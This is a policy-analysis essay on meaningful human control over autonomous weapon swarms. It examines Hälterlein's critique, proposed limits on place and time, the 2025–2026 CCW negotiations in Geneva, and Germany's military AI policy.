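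In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command" because they think the word "control" assumes simple machines and a human who micromanages them. This is a reasonable objection to any rule requiring a person to direct every movement. However, mission command relies on subordinates who understand what the commander wants, and Hepworth and colleagues themselves rate several of its principles as only partly applicable to machines. A lieutenant ordered to take a bridge knows without being told that the order does not cover shelling the hospital beside it, and a court can try a lieutenant who shells it anyway. A swarm has only the limits that somebody programmed or trained into it, and putting it on trial would serve no purpose.

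Some early advocates of swarming also wanted stronger oversight. John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt of the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, published an influential study in 2000 that took ideas from bees, ants and wolf packs. They imagined small units that converge on a target from all sides, strike and scatter again. But they thought that animal swarms lack "topsight", a view of the whole situation, and that someone must keep it in a military swarm. Hälterlein reads this as an early recognition that emergence is a problem. It also suggests a compromise in which the units coordinate their own movements while a commander keeps the overall picture and makes the strategic decisions. But topsight depends on communication, and armed forces like swarms partly because they can operate with little of it. A commander may lose sight of a swarm that operates this way.

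Even with a good connection, the commander sees only what the interface shows. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) discusses this for a Dutch project on swarms for soldiers and rescue services. Software filters, combines and ranks the information before it reaches the operator. Some designs also estimate the operator's mental workload and shift tasks to the machines when it is high, so the operator would have the smallest share in decisions at the busiest moments.

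### Governing at the edge of chaos

Hälterlein describes this looser style of command as governing at the "edge of chaos". The phrase comes from complexity science, the study of systems whose many parts interact, such as ecosystems and markets. It means a state between rigid order and disorder, in which a system keeps its structure but can still adapt. Major John Schmitt, who led a revision of the US Marine Corps' command doctrine in the 1990s, thought command should keep armed forces in this state, "surfing on the edge of being 'out of control'".

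A commander who intervenes too little may let harmful behaviour spread through the swarm. Intervening too much takes away the adaptability that made the swarm useful, and may even set off the behaviour it was supposed to prevent.

The article's theory comes from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who used "biopolitics" for power that manages the life of populations. A king might rule by issuing laws and punishing anyone who broke them. A modern liberal government must also deal with processes such as births and disease, which it cannot simply command. It lets them regulate themselves as far as possible and intervenes when they become dangerous. It also fights wars in the name of protecting life, which means treating some lives as worth protecting and others as a threat.

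Hälterlein extends this idea beyond humans. Complexity scientists came to describe living things as networks that process information. If life is information, engineers can transfer its rules to machines and use the principles of life to design weapons that destroy it. The commander then lets the swarm regulate itself within limits, roughly as a liberal government does with its population.

This helps explain why officers in very hierarchical organisations came to see less control as an advantage. Hälterlein documents well that American military writers borrowed from complexity science, but this history of ideas cannot establish how the engineers behind Styx or the HX-2 designed their software. The risk that ten drones might strike the same building is also clear without Foucault's theory. The theory is much more useful for explaining why armed forces accept such risks than for estimating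 their size.

### Limits without prediction

One objection to Hälterlein is that people can limit behaviour without predicting it in detail. Nobody knows which trail an ant colony will settle on, but a ring of water around the nest will contain most of the ants. Similarly, a commander could confine a swarm to a certain area and period, and have every drone land or destroy itself when it leaves the area or runs out of time. Wiegold reports that a study for the German parliament discusses such limits for weapons that have lost contact with their operators.

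Hälterlein argues that neither a human on the loop nor advance programming can eliminate the risk of unintended attacks. This is true, but no weapon is free of that risk. The limits on a swarm should be judged by whether they make the risk small enough for the place where the commander wants to use it.

Some limits still hold when a swarm's behavior is emergent. If no drone can fire outside a boundary, the swarm can't either, however its members interact. Limits on the group's total effect are much harder to set without governing the swarm too much or too little. International humanitarian law (IHL) requires the expected civilian harm from an attack to be proportionate to its military advantage. In the example of the building, one strike might meet this requirement while ten would not. A designer could solve the problem by permitting only one particular drone to strike. But if that drone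 crashed, no other could replace it, and the swarm would have lost the resilience that justified building it.

As with Koch's frigate, the limits would therefore work best far from civilians. OFFSET was designed for cities, where a boundary keeps the swarm in one district but does little to protect the people who live there.

### Rethinking the law

Hälterlein ends by criticizing IHL, as he and Weber criticized the wider debate, for treating the human and the machine as separate deciders. He argues that the dangers of swarming multiply if lawyers look only at the human's control or only at the weapon's autonomy, because a hybrid form of control is developing between the two. This hybrid control already makes swarms usable, so he wants the law to address it directly.

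He explicitly rejects both abandoning legal limits and accepting that swarms may or may not comply with IHL. But he does not specify a new rule, and he admits there is no easy answer. This makes his proposal hard to assess, and he does not show that a new kind of law is necessary.

Ordinary rules could cover part of the problem. In the case of the ten drones, somebody wrote the rule about reporting strikes, somebody approved the swarm for use under jamming, and a commander launched it near civilians. A state could require the first two to test what happens when the radio links fail, and forbid the commander to use the swarm in untested conditions. These duties would fall on identifiable people, but they would not settle who should answer for a swarm that passed its tests, stayed within its limits and killed civilians because of an interaction that none of these people could have foreseen.

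## The Geneva talks and what the research says to them

Hälterlein wants the law to address the control that people and machines exercise together. Geneva is the obvious place to write such a law. States have discussed autonomous weapons there for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In September 2026 they agreed on a text about these weapons, but eleven weeks later they failed to start negotiating a treaty.

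### A treaty that works by consensus

The CCW has 128 member states and five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon, such as mines or blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all members, prepares proposals on autonomous weapons but cannot make law. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the group's latest mandate was to formulate "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group could therefore draft parts of a treaty without members having to agree that there would be one.

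Under consensus there is no vote, and a proposal fails if a single state objects. This keeps the major military powers in the talks, and a rule is worth more if they accept it. But it also gives a lot of leverage to any state that is happy with no rule, because the others must keep offering it concessions. Reuters reported in March 2026, in an article carried by ThePrint, that Russia and the United States were among the states that oppose new binding rules because they consider existing law sufficient.

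### The dispute over "control"

The draft the group discussed in March 2025 called for "context-appropriate human control and judgment". The term "context-appropriate" lets the amount of control vary, so a gun defending a warship might need less than a drone over a town, but it does not specify how much either needs.

Laura Varella reports in *Disarmament is Always the Smartest Choice* (2025) that most delegations wanted to keep this phrase or something like it, and a minority wanted to delete it. She follows the talks for a feminist peace organisation that wants a strict treaty. The American delegation argued that using a computer to make a battlefield decision is more ethical than letting civilians die, if the decision saves them. Varella replied that armed forces had also promised precision from drones, which have caused thousands of civilian casualties.

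States also disagreed about which weapons to discuss. Russia argued that a weapon is "lethal" only if it ends lives or perhaps damages health, so damage to objects would not count. Norway objected that focusing on weapons designed to kill people would leave out much of what humanitarian law covers. Some delegations wanted to include only systems that identify, select and engage targets by themselves. That would exclude, for example, a drone that chases and hits a vehicle on its own after a soldier has selected the target.

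A year later, the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). The difference is large in practice, because an operator can judge in good faith and still be unable to stop the attack, while control requires that the judgement can affect what the weapon does. Opponents of the word "control" pointed out that it is absent from existing humanitarian law. Pakistan answered that states should ask whether the safeguards meet new challenges, not whether the words are old. During that week in March 2026, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from over 40 to over 70.

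The draft of July 2026 contained a paragraph on human judgement and control with four practical measures, and it required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. It also prohibited using them where nobody could anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as humanitarian law requires. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to keep all of these provisions.

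The Red Cross also wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and to restore a rule from earlier drafts that restricted the weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks and warships. Unlike a tank, a civilian bus is a military target only while it carries soldiers, and an autonomous weapon might strike it after they have got off.

### What the United States and Russia removed

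The group adopted its report at the end of its last session, on the night of 4 to 5 September 2026. Its definition covers any "combination of one or more weapons and technological components" that work together. The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as a result, without intervention by its operator. Read literally, the definition requires both lethality and all three functions, as the states that favoured a narrow definition wanted.

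In another respect the definition is very broad. Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". That would have excluded a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. Under the new wording, a sensor might count as part of a weapon merely because it can feed data into an attack. In a network where sensors and computers take over from one another, it may be impossible to tell in advance which of them make up the weapon.

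The Washington Post reconstructed the last day of the talks from documents and the accounts of three people familiar with the talks. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays its main finding, that the United States and Russia forced out a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a report from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, adds that American and Russian diplomats had clauses deleted that required the weapons to work predictably and reliably and their users to consider ethics. This happened with the UN's cameras off and civil society observers out of the room.

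Each of the two countries used about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. Bhila had examined this kind of disadvantage two years earlier in *Strained missions*. The Pentagon's own 2023 directive contained several provisions similar to those the Americans helped to delete. President Trump had ordered a revision in June, and the new version was still unpublished in late September.

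Campaigners were disappointed with the result. Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report failed to reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The decision on negotiations fell to the CCW's Review Conference in November. A clear majority of states initially backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording still in dispute.

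The majority then gave way in stages, accepting "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" instead of a "protocol", and then just "an instrument". Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions", reportedly because its delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By 3:30 on the morning of 21 November, both had been removed from the text. States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose content and legal status are still undecided.

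An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), described the effort to establish rules as stalled. Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. States did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and got strong treaties that the United States and Russia never joined.

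### The network's part in the talks

MEHUCO has no documented formal contribution to the Geneva talks. UNODA's lists of working papers and side events for 2025 and 2026 include nothing from the network or from Paderborn University. Non-governmental bodies did contribute in both ways. In 2026 the Human Flag Association submitted a working paper, and the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI held side events on biased systems in 2025 and on military procurement in 2026. In September 2026 the organisation PEACEMOMO and the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung held another event on the "retreat from 'meaningful'" in the debate on human control, which is the network's subject.

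Members of the network may still have attended sessions or spoken at them, and these lists do not cover its first years. The network has clearly produced research about the talks, above all Bhila's, and public commentary. Weber has publicly called for clear limits on autonomous weapons. Hälterlein criticises the assumptions behind the diplomats' proposals in his articles, but they contain no wording that a delegation could put into a draft.

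### Germany and control without interaction

Hälterlein finds two main ideas of control in states' positions. Many states rely on a supervising human who can abort an attack, while some think people need only set the criteria beforehand. He thinks neither is enough for swarms, because their behaviour is so hard to predict.

Germany has moved towards the second idea. In 2020 the government told parliament that a human must decide on, control and answer for the use of a weapon, and Weber reported in 2022 that the government supported a ban on autonomous weapons. But Eckert (2026) reports in *Autonome Waffen* that the armed forces' new AI policy distinguishes human control from human interaction. Germany also argued in Geneva that permanent, direct human control is unnecessary.

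The policy took effect in April 2026, and the ministry published a version of it in August. In the critical opinion piece *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen*, Fersen (2026) writes that, in place of interaction, Germany and France consider human judgement assured if people understand how the system works, validate its rules of engagement, review its legality, and define the mission's goal, target types, duration and area. Fersen objects that whoever sets these limits decides about categories, and no longer about the individual person the weapon finds.

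The defence ministry gave Eckert two examples of attacks that could proceed without further human interaction. One is a ship's defence system that, once a human has released it, fights off incoming missiles, drones or attack boats. This is similar to Koch's frigate. The other is suppressive fire against enemy positions to rescue isolated soldiers. This is much harder to justify, because enemy positions contain people, some of whom may be wounded or trying to surrender, and on land there may be civilians nearby.

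Germany still officially favours a ban, but the ministry's definition covers only systems that are intended primarily to use lethal force against people and that operate without any human influence or control. The systems must also assess the situation, act rationally and learn from the results. Fersen asks which existing or planned device meets all these conditions. Probably none does, since even a drone that chooses its own victims is launched and given its task by a person. The government can therefore support a ban and buy autonomous weapons without contradicting itself.

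German experts disagree about the change. Frank Sauer and Vanessa Vohs of the Bundeswehr University in Munich welcomed the end of the "human in the loop" formula. Christoph Marischka, who spoke at the Paderborn workshop in 2024, finds no clear restrictions in the policy. In November the Left party introduced a motion for a binding international ban and regulation (Bundestag, *Linke fordert Verbot und Regulierung autonomer Waffensysteme*, 2026). In *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg* (2026), the lawyer Marxsen also wants Germany to press for international rules, and notes that human control still needs a more precise definition.

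### Do limits answer Hälterlein?

The German Bundestag's research service attempted such a definition in *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a 23-page study finished on 6 November. A member of parliament had asked when a human's part in the decision amounts to control that is effective in practice and legally sufficient. Hälterlein and Weber ask nearly the same question about the operator who clicks to confirm a target.

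The study discusses five criteria: information about the system and an understanding of it, predictability, monitoring with a chance to intervene, effective means of intervention, and attribution of responsibility. Of Hälterlein's two cases, the targeting assistant raises doubts about understanding, and the swarm raises doubts about predictability and effective intervention. The study treats swarms as a special case, as it does weapons that have lost their data link, but discusses them only on its final page. Wiegold reads the study as finding the German army's new attack drones comparatively unproblematic under international law.

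If predictability is a criterion for control, Hälterlein's argument shows that some swarms fail to meet it, but does not defeat the concept of control. Under the July draft in Geneva, likewise, a state could not have deployed a swarm whose effects it was unable to anticipate and limit. Deleting the predictability requirement in September was therefore a loss on precisely the point that worries Hälterlein. The general ban on indiscriminate attacks still applies, but a state can now more easily assert that its swarm complies without showing that the swarm behaves predictably.

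Limits on place, time and target type only partly address Hälterlein's concern. Limits on place and time can hold however the drones interact, but someone must still predict who will be there. A limit on target type depends on more, because the software must recognise targets correctly while the enemy is trying to change the conditions. The Red Cross's rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature would make recognition easier, but a swarm could still send far too many drones at one tank beside a clinic.

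The September definition describes the weapon as components that operate together, which is closer to Hälterlein's idea of an assemblage than the usual image of a single robot, and it can cover a whole swarm. But it still places the human outside the system, as someone who either intervenes or does not. A targeting assistant that can't attack until an operator confirms the target seems to fall outside the definition, even if the operator has two seconds and no way of checking the target. The deleted clause on reviewing AI-selected targets would have been more useful here, provided that "review" meant more than clicking to approve.

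### Varying the control with the weapon

Amoroso and Tamburrini make the best case for keeping meaningful human control. They argue that a person should be able to prevent a malfunction from causing a massacre, should be accountable for violations of the law, and should ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives. How much human involvement this requires depends on the weapon's task, its surroundings and how it works, including whether it learns.

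Amoroso and Tamburrini then apply Sharkey's five levels. By default, a human would have to choose the target, either alone or from the machine's suggestions. States could agree on exceptions, such as letting a system that only shoots down incoming missiles fire unless its supervisor objects. German policy also adjusts control to the context, with less human involvement in air combat or at sea than in cities. But Amoroso and Tamburrini start from strict control and require agreement to loosen it. The German ministry, by contrast, told Eckert that the use of autonomous functions depends on the individual case, and it would not specify which decisions a human must always take.

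This model deals well with Hälterlein's swarms because it requires more human involvement when a system is less predictable. A swarm that picks its own targets in a city would be unacceptable, while a small one that waits for a person to choose each target might be allowed. The model deals less well with the targeting assistant, because a human who chooses from the machine's suggestions satisfies the default. The FCAS operator looking at two labelled vehicles is roughly in this position. Whether this operator has any control depends on how much time there is, what else they can check and whether they can refuse without punishment. A rule that specified those conditions would address much of Hälterlein and Weber's criticism, but armed forces would lose some of the speed for which they want the software.
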